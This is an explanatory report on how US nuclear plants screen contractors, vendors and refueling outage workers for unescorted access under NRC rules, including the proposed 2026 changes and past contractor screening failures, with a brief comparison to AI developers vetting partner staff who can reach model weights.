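# Nuclear Access Authorization for Contractors, Vendors and Outage Workers, and What It Suggests for AI Developers' Partner and Vendor Staff

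## What is nuclear access authorization, and why are outside workers hard to screen?

Nuclear access authorization is the process by which a US nuclear power plant decides whether a person is trustworthy and reliable enough to enter without an escort. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, sets the requirements in a regulation, 10 CFR 73.56. The licensee, the company that holds the plant's NRC license, must carry them out. It designates a reviewing official, who grants, denies or withdraws access. The requirements cover everyone who enters unescorted, including the many people who work for contractors and vendors, the outside firms that supply plants with labor and services. The hardest people to screen are the outside workers who come when a reactor shuts down for refueling, because a thousand or more may arrive for a few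 weeks and then move on.

### Inside the fence

Security at a nuclear plant gets stricter closer to the reactor. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, a fact sheet from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), describes three concentric zones. The outermost, the owner-controlled area, is far enough from the reactor to need little more than signs. The protected area, inside it, has a fence, detection systems and armed officers. The innermost, the vital area, contains the equipment whose loss could endanger the public: the reactor and its safety systems, the control room, the used fuel pool and the main alarm stations. All of it is behind locked and alarmed doors.

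Everyone who enters the protected area, including plant staff, walks through metal and explosives detectors and has hand-carried items X-rayed. Visitors then continue with an escort. Unescorted access is permission to enter the protected or vital areas without an escort. The regulation uses a similar term, unescorted access authorization, for the certification that a person has passed the screening required for unescorted access. A person can hold this authorization without ever entering a plant.

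According to the NRC's overview, *Access Authorization Programs*, a licensee must show that each person with unescorted access is trustworthy and reliable, poses no unreasonable risk to public health and safety or to the common defense and security, and does not threaten to interrupt the plant's normal operations or commit radiological sabotage (deliberate damage that could expose the public to radiation). This requirement also covers the staff of contractors, subcontractors and vendors. Licensees check a person's employment, education, credit, military and criminal history, interview references, test for drugs and alcohol, and arrange a psychological screening. Afterwards, trained supervisors watch for changes in behavior, and random drug tests continue. Licensees use these checks to predict how a person will behave, and they often have to do this for outside workers they don't know.

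### What an insider can do

Plants go to this trouble to guard against insiders, people who misuse their authorized access. NRC rules require plants to defend against a defined set of attackers, the "design basis threat", which has been in the regulations since 1979. The current wording, in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, includes passive and active insiders who help the attacking force. A passive insider provides information. An active insider lets the attackers in or out, disables alarms and communications, or joins the violence. The rule separately lists "an internal threat", so plants must also plan for insiders working without an outside team.

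Planners in the 1990s assumed a milder threat, which an article in Nuclear Engineering International describes as a single team of three attackers with one passive insider, who could tell them about the plant but took no part in the assault.

Guards and fences do little against an insider because they keep out people who lack permission to enter, and an insider has permission. Guards at the gate search for guns and explosives, but a technician who means to leave a valve in the wrong position needs neither, and the tools for the job are already inside. The card reader on a vital area door unlocks it for any valid badge. Passive help, such as revealing the layout of a room or the timing of a patrol, is even harder to stop at a checkpoint because a worker can carry that information in memory. Barriers do usefully reduce the number of people who can reach a given piece of equipment. For those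 who can reach it, the plant depends on having chosen them well and on coworkers noticing when something is wrong.

### The refueling outage

Outages prevent plants from choosing workers as slowly as they could with a stable workforce. US reactors typically refuel every 18 to 24 months, according to the federal government's energy statistics agency (EIA, 2023), and plants use the same shutdown for repairs, upgrades and maintenance. Refueling alone can take as few as 10 days, according to EIA's *Status of U.S. Nuclear Outages*, so the other work accounts for much of the time. Utilities also bunch their planned outages, which peak in spring and fall. *Nuclear plants reported few outages in the first three weeks of January* (Peterson, 2026) notes that demand for electricity declines in those seasons.

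The official average outage length was 38 days in 2023 and 34 days in the first seven months of 2024, according to EIA's *U.S. summer nuclear outages declined in 2024, returning to 2022 levels* (2024). More recent figures come from NukeWorker, a website for people in the trade. Its *Fall 2025 recap* (Core Content, 2026) counted 22 refueling outages in the fall of 2025, which averaged 36.4 days against a planned 29.4. Its *Fall 2026 outage schedule is now open* (Core Content, 2026) listed 25 outages for the fall of 2026 across a fleet of 94 reactors, with planned lengths of 16 to 55 days and an average of 31.4. *Optimizing nuclear plant outages* (Mandelli, St. Germain and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical length at three to four weeks, which is closer to the planned averages than to the actual ones. According to that paper, a plant fits tens of thousands of activities into that time, with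 large contractor crews doing testing, surveillance and maintenance.

Temporary workers can outnumber a plant's permanent staff during an outage. Associated Press (2021) reported about 1,400 temporary jobs for a 40-day outage at the Columbia plant in Washington state, which had a permanent staff of about 1,000. Daily Energy Insider's *Nuclear facilities in Arkansas, Illinois go offline for planned refueling maintenance* gives more than 1,200 contract workers for Arkansas Nuclear One and more than 1,400 additional workers for Braidwood in Illinois, including electricians, pipefitters, welders, carpenters and laborers. According to NS Energy, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania planned for over 2,200 in one outage, which its site vice president called the most in recent years.

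These figures are rounded and come from only four plants, so they may not be representative. If a typical outage in the fall of 2026 drew 1,200 to 1,400 outside workers, the 25 scheduled outages would have 30,000 to 35,000 positions to fill. The number of individuals would be smaller, because some people work more than one outage.

### Short jobs and long histories

Part of the outage workforce travels from job to job, which matters a good deal for screening. NukeWorker markets its *Fall 2026 Outage Schedule* to the "traveling craft worker", who uses the dates to book the next job of six to eight weeks. Six months' access to the current season's dates costs $67.99. The advertisement doesn't indicate how many workers travel, but the schedule would have few buyers if plants hired only locally.

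A thorough check of an outage worker can easily take weeks, because former employers, schools and references have to answer questions and do so in their own time. Somebody who takes three or four outage jobs a year may have ten employers in three years, with a gap after each job, and the NRC requires a review of every period of unemployment as well as every job. Traveling workers therefore tend to have the longest histories to verify and the least time available for verifying them. A licensee that spends three weeks checking a permanent employee may get twenty years of work from that person, while the same effort spent on an outage worker yields about five weeks of work.

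Delay is expensive because a plant generates no electricity while it waits for its welders. Outages in the fall of 2025 overran their plans by a week on average, so managers don't want to keep a crew waiting for a reference to call back. Escorts could get workers through the gate sooner, which works for a handful of visitors, but 1,400 workers would need a great many escorts, all drawn from a permanent staff smaller than the crew.

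Supervisors are also less able to spot changes in an outage worker's behavior. They need to know how the person usually behaves, and three weeks is not much time to learn that.

Travel between plants causes these problems, but it also means that one plant may be able to reuse another's screening. A pipefitter who arrives in October may have passed the full screening at another plant in April. If the second plant can rely on that screening, it only has to investigate the months since, and it can also find out whether the first plant sent the worker away for cause. But it has to trust the first plant's records, and a mistake in them, such as a past job that nobody verified, carries over to every plant that relies on them. Much of the rule's history concerns the terms on which plants may rely on one another's screening.

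### From local practice to a federal rule

*The nuclear employee data system*, a 1980s article in *Radiation Protection Management*, describes utilities struggling to process large numbers of transient workers who needed unescorted access during outages. Utilities then had no standard for the information they would accept from one another, so a group of them paid for a pilot of a shared database. They saw the problem largely as one of efficiency.

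The NRC published 10 CFR 73.56 in 1991. The attacks of September 11, 2001 changed the agency's view of what the rule had to guard against. Three days after the attacks, and again on October 6, the NRC advised licensees to be on heightened alert about whom they let in. An order issued on February 25, 2002 made some of this advice binding, and an order on access authorization issued on January 7, 2003 added measures to those in the 1991 rule. In April 2004 the agency endorsed NEI 03-01, the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance on how to run an access authorization program.

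Much of what the orders required is still protected information. The NRC (2009) later gave only an outline, which included tighter control over who could enter a site and background investigations that were "expanded, expedited, and more thorough". It is hard to make investigations both faster and more thorough, but plants need both for outage workers.

The NRC had always meant to turn the orders into an ordinary regulation. It proposed a text in October 2006, extended the comment period twice and received 48 comment letters. The final rule took effect on May 26, 2009, and existing plants had until March 31, 2010 to comply. It made many of the existing access authorization checks more rigorous and added some new ones. Licensees now had to share information with one another, which they had previously done under orders and voluntary arrangements. They had to repeat criminal and credit checks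 for everyone with unescorted access, and repeat psychological assessments every five years for people in certain critical jobs. The rule also widened the duty to observe behavior and extended the access requirements to people who could harm a plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness by electronic means.

The 2009 rule may soon change. On June 26, 2026, the NRC published a proposed rule, "Modernizing Security Requirements", that would revise its regulations on security, access authorization and fitness for duty (which covers drugs, alcohol and fatigue). The proposal responds to Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025. The order directs the agency to revise its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The NRC (2026) presented the proposal as a move from prescriptive to performance-based requirements, meaning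 that the agency would set the result and leave licensees more choice about how to reach it. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) called the 253-page document an "omnibus", since it also covers matters as distant as spent fuel storage. The NRC (2026) estimated net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, nearly all of it for the industry. That estimate covers the whole package, so it does not show what easier access authorization alone would save. Comments closed on July 27, 2026, after about a month, compared with five months for the 2006 proposal. No final version had appeared in the news by mid-November. On October 28, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalized under the order. Newsroom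 America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), of November 12, reported a final rule about an advisory committee.

Companies that develop the most capable AI models face a similar question about outsiders. They most need to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, which are stored in files. Anyone who copies these files can run the model, and the theft can happen without anything going missing. Staff of other firms, such as cloud providers, data center operators and outside evaluators, can reach the weights or the systems that hold them. Some of these people enter a building, as outage workers do, but others need only log in, like the people with electronic access whom the NRC added to its rule in 2009. The developer has to decide how far to trust them, often without having hired them and sometimes for a job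 that lasts a few weeks.

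## What must an outside worker pass to enter a plant alone, and to keep that access?

A welder who has never worked at a nuclear plant has to sign a consent form, account for the past three years, give fingerprints, take a psychological test, pass an exam on noticing troubling behavior, and take a drug and alcohol test. The licensee's reviewing official then considers all the results and decides whether to grant access. Plant employees go through the same steps. The current text of 10 CFR 73.56 is published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. The June 2026 proposal would loosen several of its requirements, mostly those that apply after a person has access.

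### The applicant's past

Nobody may begin any part of the background investigation until the applicant gives informed, signed consent. This consent also allows the plant to share personal information with others who need it, including other licensees. Applicants may review what the investigators collect and correct anything inaccurate or incomplete.

Applicants can withdraw consent at any time, which ends the application. Investigators then start no new checks but finish those already under way. The withdrawal and the reason for it stay on record, where other licensees can see them. Otherwise, someone with a bad record could withdraw just before investigators found it and apply again at another plant.

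Applicants next fill out a personal history form. Each licensee decides what its form covers, but applicants must always report any earlier denial or unfavorable termination of access. They don't have to report an "administrative withdrawal", which is a suspension while a plant completes an overdue check or looks into a question, unless it is still in effect or ended in a denial or unfavorable termination. The licensee warns applicants in writing that lying on the form is sufficient cause to refuse them. The history proves little by itself, because the applicant wrote it, but it gives investigators claims to check. If they find a job that the applicant left out, the omission is also evidence about the applicant's honesty.

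The investigators must then establish that the applicant is the person named on the form, because a mistake would mean running every other check on the wrong person. They validate the Social Security number and compare the claimed identity with the fingerprint results when these are available. Applicants don't have to be US citizens, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Access Authorization*. For foreign nationals, the investigators also validate the claimed immigration status.

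For a first-time applicant, the employment history check covers the three years before the application, or the time since the person's eighteenth birthday if that is shorter. Investigators must contact every employer from the most recent year, however short the job. For the two years before that, they need only contact the employer for whom the applicant worked longest in each calendar month.

Suppose a pipefitter applies in October 2026. In March 2024 he worked three days for one firm, which fired him for fighting, and the rest of the month for another. The investigators have to call only the second firm, and would learn about the first only if he listed it on his form. If this had happened in March 2026, they would have had to call both. This is a reasonable way to reduce the work of checking people with many short jobs, but investigators can miss a brief job that ended badly if it was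 more than a year before the application.

Applicants must give the reason for any termination and say whether the employer would rehire them. Those who served in the military report any relevant disciplinary action and how the service characterized their discharge. Those who say they were studying must show that they registered for classes and received grades. Investigators must also find out what applicants did while unemployed.

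The NRC requires only a "best effort" here, because former employers have no duty to cooperate. If an employer or school refuses to answer, or hasn't answered within three business days, the investigators record this and find another source. That source has to confirm only that the applicant worked or studied there. So if a firm never comments on former staff, the plant may confirm that the worker had a job there without learning how they behaved in it.

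The credit check covers the full history held by a national credit-reporting agency. It can reveal debts that might make a worker easier to bribe. It can also expose a false identity, since investigators must look for fraud and misuse of Social Security numbers. The regulation sets no minimum credit score or maximum debt. For people who have lived abroad and lack seven years of US credit history, investigators must document their attempts to get information from the other country. They can comply even if every attempt fails, so the plant's operator may know much less about these applicants' finances.

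Investigators also ask references about the applicant's reputation for trustworthiness and reliability. Close relatives and members of the applicant's household can't serve as references. References can describe things that don't appear in records, such as a temper or a drinking problem, although those the applicant suggested will tend to speak favorably. The regulation doesn't specify how many references investigators need.

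### The fingerprint check

Congress requires licensees to fingerprint everyone seeking unescorted access. A separate regulation, 10 CFR 73.57 (*Requirements for criminal history records checks*), sets out the process. The licensee sends the prints to the NRC, which forwards them to the federal authorities and returns whatever the FBI finds. Plant workers who already hold an active federal security clearance, including the Department of Energy's Q and L, don't need this check.

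The reviewing official has to evaluate the whole criminal record. According to the NRC, no conviction automatically disqualifies an applicant, whatever the offense. The regulation also bars the official from denying access solely because of an arrest that ended in dismissal or acquittal, or an arrest more than a year old whose outcome is unknown. The official can still consider such an arrest alongside other evidence.

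Criminal records contain mistakes, so the licensee must show applicants what the FBI sent before making a final decision against them. Applicants then have at least 10 days to begin a challenge, either with the police agency that supplied the entry or with the FBI. If they do, the licensee can't use the record for a final refusal until the FBI has confirmed or corrected it. This protects permanent employees better than outage workers, because a welder who waits two or three weeks for a correction may lose the outage job to somebody else.

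### Psychological test, training and drug test

Anyone applying for the first time, or returning after more than 365 days without access, needs a psychological assessment to identify characteristics that could make them less trustworthy or reliable. The assessment must include a standardized, professionally accepted test. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist sets a threshold for each scale of the test in advance and interprets the results. An applicant whose scores cross a threshold must have a clinical interview.

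People in jobs critical to safety or security get an interview whatever their scores. Most outage workers don't hold such jobs, so many of them will never speak to a psychologist. The plant can therefore assess a large crew quickly, but it depends heavily on the score thresholds and on workers answering candidly. If the assessment finds a medical condition that might matter, the psychologist or psychiatrist consults medical staff, and the results go to the reviewing official with a recommendation.

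Applicants must also complete training in behavioral observation before they get access. They learn to recognize behavior that might threaten the public or point to sabotage, and they must pass a comprehensive exam. Those who fail get more training and take it again. Plants can use classroom lectures, videos, reading or computer-based courses. Each new worker then helps watch the others, though the plant learns little about the applicant from the training.

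The drug and alcohol test belongs to the fitness for duty program under 10 CFR Part 26. In 2022 the NRC added MDMA, the related drug MDA and four opioids, including oxycodone and hydrocodone, to the drugs that plants must test for. A licensee may add other controlled substances if, for example, local police or hospitals report that people in the area are using them. The test can detect recent use, but outage workers know roughly when they will take it and some drug users could stop beforehand, so random testing continues once workers have access.

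### The decision

The reviewing official may grant access only after evaluating all the required information and concluding that it supports the person's trustworthiness and reliability. If the first item to arrive is disqualifying, the official can reject the applicant without waiting for the rest. The licensee must admit anyone whom the NRC itself has certified as suitable for unescorted access, but otherwise has discretion.

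The information remains valid for 30 calendar days. A credit report from September 1 can't support a decision on October 5, even if the plant was waiting for only one last reference. A licensee therefore can't compile a thousand files during the summer and leave the decisions until the crew arrives in October. The limit keeps the evidence current but pushes much of the work into the weeks before an outage. Returning workers can go through shortened checks.

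The Code of Federal Regulations requires "high assurance" that everyone in the program is trustworthy and reliable and poses no unreasonable risk. A laborer who will stay for five weeks must meet the same standard as a reactor operator with twenty years at the plant, although the operator faces the compulsory interview and more frequent rechecks.

The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "high assurance" and has no formula for weighing a bankruptcy against good references. Licensees may also set stricter standards than the NRC's. Two officials could reach different decisions about the same old burglary conviction without breaking the rule. This lets officials consider whether a person has changed, which a fixed list of disqualifying offenses would not. It also makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a plant is applying the standard well, because it is much easier for an inspector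 to confirm that an official considered the credit report than that the official judged the person correctly.

Applicants who are refused access can ask for a review. The licensee must tell them why it refused, let them add information and have managers independent of the original decision review the case impartially. Applicants have no access during the review. The NRC does not routinely review individual refusals, but it will accept an allegation that a plant failed to follow the required procedure.

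### People who never enter the plant

In 2009 the NRC added people with electronic access to its rule, and paragraph (b)(1)(ii) covers them whether they work "on site or remotely". The requirement depends on the harm a person's job makes possible. An engineer at a vendor's office in another state who can change the settings of a plant system therefore needs the screening, even if a colleague at the next desk without that access does not.

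The regulation covers guards, alarm station operators and others who carry out the plant's defense, as well as the officials who run the screening. Licensees can add other people, including a contractor's employees. So a cautious licensee could screen a vendor's whole support team rather than work out which members can do damage.

Remote workers get largely the same screening, but the criminal check can be weaker. For people who don't have unescorted access and aren't expected to get it, 73.56 calls for a local criminal history from a state or local court or agency where the person has lived. That history might not include a conviction elsewhere. Some of these people will need FBI fingerprinting for another reason, such as access to Safeguards Information, the NRC's category for sensitive security details. But an engineer who can interfere with a plant remotely may still get a less thorough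 criminal check than a cleaner inside the protected area, which is hard to justify given the damage each could do.

### Keeping access

Once workers have access, everyone in the program must report behavior that might endanger the plant or the public to a supervisor, another designated manager or the reviewing official. A supervisor or manager who receives a report must promptly pass it to the reviewing official, who reassesses the reported person's access. If the official has reason to doubt that person's trustworthiness or reliability, the person loses access during the investigation.

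This arrangement depends on people being willing to report a colleague. Traveling workers who have done several outages together may know one another far better than the plant's supervisors know them, so they may be the first to notice that something is wrong. They may also be the most reluctant to report it, because a friend could lose their job.

Workers must also report their own arrests, charges, convictions and any other legal actions that could lead to jail or a court order or that require a court appearance. They don't have to report parking violations, speeding tickets or minor civil actions. The reviewing official has to evaluate the circumstances on the day the report arrives. Failing to report an arrest is itself sufficient cause to end access, but a worker who expects to lose the job anyway has little reason to report one.

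A supervisor reviews each worker every year, and must interview the worker if they haven't seen enough of them to form an informed opinion. About every 12 months, workers must also either take refresher training in behavioral observation or pass the comprehensive exam again.

The criminal and credit checks must be repeated within five years, and within 30 days of each other. People in critical jobs need both checks within three years and a new psychological assessment within five. These jobs include reactor operators, armed officers, security managers, the people who search for weapons and explosives at the gate, and the managers who can grant access. The NRC also includes network administrators and the IT staff who secure the plant's networks in this group. If a required recheck or review is late, the licensee must suspend the person's access until it is complete.

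For each vital area, the licensee also keeps a list of who may enter, limited to people with a continuing need to work there. A manager or supervisor who directs their work must update and reapprove the list at least every 31 days. A worker whose job in the area is finished can be taken off the list even if they are still considered trustworthy.

An outage worker who stays for five weeks will probably leave before the annual review and long before the five-year recheck. During those weeks, the plant relies mainly on coworkers, self-reporting, random drug tests and the monthly vital-area list. If the worker comes back, the checks for returning workers apply.

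### The June 2026 proposal

All of these requirements still apply, but the NRC has proposed the changes below to the standard and the checks. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which takes its dates from the NRC's planning site, listed January 12, 2027 for the final security rule as of its last update on September 1. The last column applies to plants that join a federal monitoring program such as Rap Back.

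| Requirement | In force now | Proposed | Proposed, with federal monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | High assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| Identity | Validate Social Security number and, for foreign nationals, immigration status; compare fingerprint results | Verify identity and compare fingerprint results | Same as without monitoring |
| Repeat credit check | Within 5 years; 3 for critical jobs | None | None |
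| Repeat criminal check, most workers | Within 5 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
| Repeat criminal check, critical jobs | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
| Supervisor review | Every year | Every year, only if the supervisor sees too little of the worker | Same as without monitoring |
| Vital-area list | At least every 31 days | At least every 31 days | At least every 6 months |

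Rap Back (Record of Arrest and Prosecution Background) is an FBI subscription service. An organization enrolls people who have already had a fingerprint check, and the service automatically notifies it of new criminal activity linked to any of them. To get the longer intervals, a licensee would have to join Rap Back or a similar federal program through a memorandum of understanding with the NRC.

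This looks like a good exchange for criminal records. Suppose a worker is arrested a month after a check and doesn't report it. Under the present rule, the plant might not find out for almost five years. With Rap Back, it could find out while the case was still open, so a plant that checks every ten years could be better informed than one that now checks every five. But the service only covers what reaches the FBI. It won't reveal debts, a grievance or contact with a hostile group unless these lead to an arrest.

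The case for the longer vital-area interval is much weaker. The monthly list is used to check whether a person still needs to enter a particular room, and an arrest notice has no bearing on that. Outage workers would normally lose their access when they leave, but an employee or long-term contractor who moves to other duties could stay on the list for months if nobody removed the name.

Ending the repeat credit checks would mostly affect people who hold access for years. The initial check would remain, because the NRC considers it important to the first decision. The agency argues that operating experience shows repeat checks add little and that criminal updates and behavioral observation are more effective, but its explanation gives no figures. An initial check can't find financial trouble that starts after a person is hired, and many people in debt neither break the law nor tell their coworkers.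 Even if the NRC is right that few repeat checks lead to action, that doesn't show the other two methods would catch the same cases.

The looser identity rule would no longer require licensees to validate Social Security numbers or foreign nationals' immigration status. Licensees would still have to verify identity, and the NRC's guidance would keep some of the approved methods. The agency notes that plants would keep reporting access information to the FBI's Threat Screening Center. A plant could also keep its current checks. However, guidance doesn't bind licensees as a regulation does, and fingerprints can't confirm the name of someone whose prints aren't on file.

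The change to supervisor reviews seems less risky. A supervisor who works beside somebody every day gains little from filling in an annual form, and the review would continue for people whom supervisors rarely see, presumably including remote staff and people who move between crews. But somebody has to decide whether contact is frequent enough to skip the review, and a busy supervisor has a reason to say so.

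Network administrators and others in critical jobs would have criminal checks every five years instead of every three, even at plants that don't join Rap Back. These plants would get no arrest notices to make up for the longer gap. Their critical staff would still have a psychological reassessment every five years.

The effect of moving from "high" to "reasonable" assurance is harder to predict. Neither phrase corresponds to a measured error rate, and the reviewing official would still have to consider nearly all the same evidence about a first-time applicant. The new wording might make officials more willing to accept borderline cases, or it might change nothing.

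Part 26 would change too. According to the law firm Pillsbury, plants could use either urine or oral fluid for every kind of drug test, including the one before access. Cheating is harder with oral fluid because staff can watch directly while a person gives the sample. Workers would need fitness-for-duty refresher training every 24 months instead of every 12. The separate behavioral observation refresher would still be due about every 12 months under the proposed changes to 73.56.

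Licensees of some new reactors could drop parts of the screening if they demonstrated that attackers had no "achievable target set", meaning no combination of equipment that attackers could realistically disable to cause a serious radiological release. In demonstrating this, licensees couldn't count on guards, alarms or operators stepping in. Workers at these plants would need no psychological assessment, and simple guidance on reporting questionable behavior could replace the full observation course. The NRC reasons that an insider at such a plant could do less harm, so the licensee needs to know less about the people it lets in.

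## Who is responsible when a contractor screens its own staff?

The licensee is responsible for everyone it lets in unescorted, even if another company did the screening. Paragraph (a)(4) of 10 CFR 73.56 allows a licensee to accept all or part of a screening program that a contractor or vendor runs. But only the licensee may grant unescorted access, and it must also certify, deny or end unescorted access authorization. A maintenance firm can therefore investigate its own welders, but the plant's reviewing official must decide whether the results are good enough. Sharing the work this way helps when a plant expects a thousand workers for an October outage. It also gives the firm a conflict of interest, because the firm loses money when a plant refuses its welders.

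### One welder's file

Suppose a maintenance contractor with an approved screening program hires a welder for an October outage. The contractor's screener collects the welder's consent and history form and starts the background checks. The contractor may pay a background investigation company to make the calls and an outside psychologist to give the test. The licensee handles the fingerprint check, so the contractor can't leave out a conviction that is in the FBI's records.

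Suppose a former employer tells the screener that it wouldn't rehire the welder. The industry's guideline, NEI 03-01, classes this as "potentially disqualifying information", along with debts in collection, evidence of drug abuse and any mismatch between what applicants disclosed and what investigators found. The latest public revision, NEI's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), requires the contractor to report all such information to the first plant that receives the welder's application, rather than settle the matter itself and leave it out. With later applications, the contractor must report anything that no licensee knows yet.

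The duty to report continues after the welder starts work. If the contractor learns something damaging about him, it must report it the same day to every plant where he has active access. It must also tell the plants he has left if the information would have affected his access there. If the contractor fires him while he has access, the plant's reviewing official must review the facts to decide whether they also make him untrustworthy or unreliable.

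Once all the results are in, the official must, under NEI's guideline, compare the welder's account with what the investigators found and judge whether any inconsistency was deliberate, innocent or an oversight. If damaging information came from a confidential source, somebody must corroborate it before the official can use it to refuse access. The licensee must also ensure and document that the checks it accepts from the contractor met the regulation's requirements.

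An approved contractor may have its own reviewing official, who assesses the welder before the file reaches the plant. The licensee doesn't have to agree with that assessment, and may refuse someone who meets all of the contractor's requirements.

The regulation doesn't specify whether the plant's official must read the screener's notes or only a summary. Notes of a phone call might show that a former supervisor hesitated before answering, which a line reading "employment verified" would leave out. NEI does require the investigation report to give the name and telephone number of the person who answered the questions, so an official with doubts can call that person.

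### Screening the screeners

A dishonest screener could do more damage than a dishonest welder by approving dozens of unchecked people. Paragraph (k) therefore requires licensees and contractors to establish that anyone who collects, processes or has access to applicants' personal information is trustworthy and reliable.

Outside screeners who gather the information must at least pass checks of their identity, local criminal history, credit, past three years of employment, and character. NEI's guideline requires the contract to include these checks and adds interviews with two references. People who evaluate the information or control the files, such as psychologists and database managers, face stricter requirements. They must either belong to a full access authorization program or pass nearly the same checks as a plant worker, including the psychological assessment.

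The local criminal check is a weak point here, as it is for remote workers, because it can miss a conviction in another jurisdiction. NEI notes that screeners who won't have plant access or see Safeguards Information may not have an FBI check.

Paragraph (k) also sets no interval for repeating the checks. NEI requires new ones when a screener leaves the job and comes back, but a screener who stays in the job might never be checked again. The people who run drug testing, including those who collect urine samples, need new credit, criminal and psychological checks about every five years. It is hard to see why screeners who question former employers should not be rechecked too.

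### Audits and records

A licensee's contract must let it audit the contractor and any screening subcontractors at any time, including without notice. It must also let the licensee take away copies of documents, and the contractor must include the same right in its contracts with subcontractors. Auditors can then choose files themselves and check them against the original sources, instead of relying on a selection the contractor prepared.

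The licensee must audit screening services about every 12 months if the people providing them work off site or without its daily supervision. It must also have its entire access authorization program audited about every 24 months. The regulation calls these intervals "nominal", which NEI defines as allowing them to be up to 25 percent longer or shorter. A yearly audit may therefore be up to three months late, but this doesn't push back the due date of the next one.

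Auditors must be independent of the people who run the program, and at least one member of a licensee's audit team must have practical experience of access authorization. The auditors report problems and their causes to senior management, and the licensee may have to audit the weak areas again. NEI also expects each approved contractor to audit itself every year, but the contractor's audit team doesn't need a member with experience of access authorization.

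The Code of Federal Regulations requires the licensee to audit off-site subcontractors that provide screening services to a contractor, but NEI's guideline allows either the licensee or the contractor to do it. If the contractor does the audit, it is judging the work of a company it chose and pays.

Licensees may share audits. Without sharing, a screening company with ten licensees as customers could face ten audits a year, most of them repeating the same checks. A licensee that accepts another's audit must keep a copy, look for services the audit left out and have those audited too. For example, if one plant uses a company only to call employers and a second also uses its psychological testing, the second plant can accept the first's audit of the calls but must have the testing audited. If the auditors miss a problem, every plant that relies on their report will miss it too.

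The contractor may store the records it collects for a licensee, but it must hand all of them over when the contract ends. Otherwise, a plant could have to defend a refusal in court when the evidence is held by a contractor that has gone out of business. Licensees must keep most of these records for at least five years after a person's access ends or is refused. For people barred for five years or permanently under the drug and alcohol rules, NEI's guideline calls for keeping the records for 40 years, unless the NRC decides sooner that they are no longer needed.

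### How the guideline becomes binding

The NRC endorses NEI 03-01 in Regulatory Guide 5.66, which describes a way of complying that the agency's staff will accept. Regulatory guides are voluntary, but a licensee that adopts this one states in its physical security plan that it has implemented all of the guide's elements. According to NEI, the NRC can then enforce NEI 03-01 as it does its own rules. Licensees have also agreed to follow NEI 03-01 as members of the industry's shared database. They must give the latest revision to their approved contractors and require them to meet it, so a contractor can use one set of procedures at every plant where it works.

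The NRC endorses Revision 3 of NEI 03-01, from 2009, which is not public because it contains security-related information, according to NRC's *Access Authorization Program for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2024). Revision 4, from July 2014, is public. The NRC released it in 2015 under the title *Endorsement of NEI 03-01, Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program, Revision 4*, but its latest draft regulatory guide, *Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), still endorses Revision 3. The clauses on responsibility are almost the same in Revision 4 and in a draft of Revision 2, NEI's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2008), so Revision 3 probably contains them too, though some details may differ.

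The 2026 draft repeats that a licensee "retains full responsibility" for access decisions when it delegates parts of the process. It also lets licensees follow the NRC's revised rules wherever the guideline is stricter, so they won't have to wait for NEI to rewrite the guideline if the NRC relaxes a requirement.

### When contractors' screening failed

NRC records show that contractors' screening has failed in several ways. In September 1991, five months after publishing the original 10 CFR 73.56, the agency warned plants about "numerous reports and allegations" that contractors and subcontractors had certified workers without finishing the required checks. The fullest account is in NRC's *Problems with Access Authorization Programs* (1991).

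One contractor certified an employee as suitable before receiving a reply to one of its inquiries. The reply contained information that would have led the plant to refuse access, but the contractor did nothing about it. The licensee found the reply while reviewing the contractor's files, immediately suspended the employee's access and later withdrew it. After this and similar problems, the licensee stopped accepting contractors' conclusions, required copies of every background investigation and judged each worker's suitability itself. Other licensees began to require copies of all derogatory information their contractors found.

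In another case, a union business agent lied when vouching for several workers. The licensee's security plan at the time exempted people from background screening if they had belonged to the union for three years and the agent knew them personally. None of these workers had been members for that long, but the licensee accepted the agent's word instead of investigating them.

The notice also describes an allegation that an applicant took a psychological test in a motel room while someone called out the "correct" answers. Contractors also allegedly pressed subcontractors to certify a set number of craft workers by a set date during outages, which allegedly led to some false test results. The NRC did not report whether it had confirmed these allegations, but they fit the incentives that an outage creates.

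Money can also be a motive for falsifying screening records. In a case from the early 1980s, staff at a security contractor's local office recorded telephone interviews with references as in-person interviews. They also appear to have falsified travel costs, according to the NRC. The licensee revalidated the screening, and NRC investigators found no unfavorable answers among the references. The contractor had apparently let in nobody whom accurate records would have kept out, but the plant knew this only after the screening was checked again.

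These cases are decades old, and the NRC has tightened the rule twice since then, so they are better evidence of how delegated screening can fail than of how often it fails today. Still, the 1991 notice followed seven others since 1978 about false records, weak screening and badly run psychological tests, so warnings alone evidently hadn't fixed the problem.

In a more recent case, the NRC cited Dominion, the owner and licensee of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, for a violation after two contract workers gave wrong information about past arrests. An NRC spokesman told The Day (*Two Millstone workers' backgrounds were falsified*) that the company is responsible for all workers, including those it hires through another firm.

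Contractors still bear some responsibility. Since 1991, the NRC has been able to take civil enforcement action against people without a license whose deliberate misconduct puts a licensee in violation. Falsifying records can also lead to criminal prosecution. But if a screener is merely careless, the NRC would normally pursue the licensee instead.

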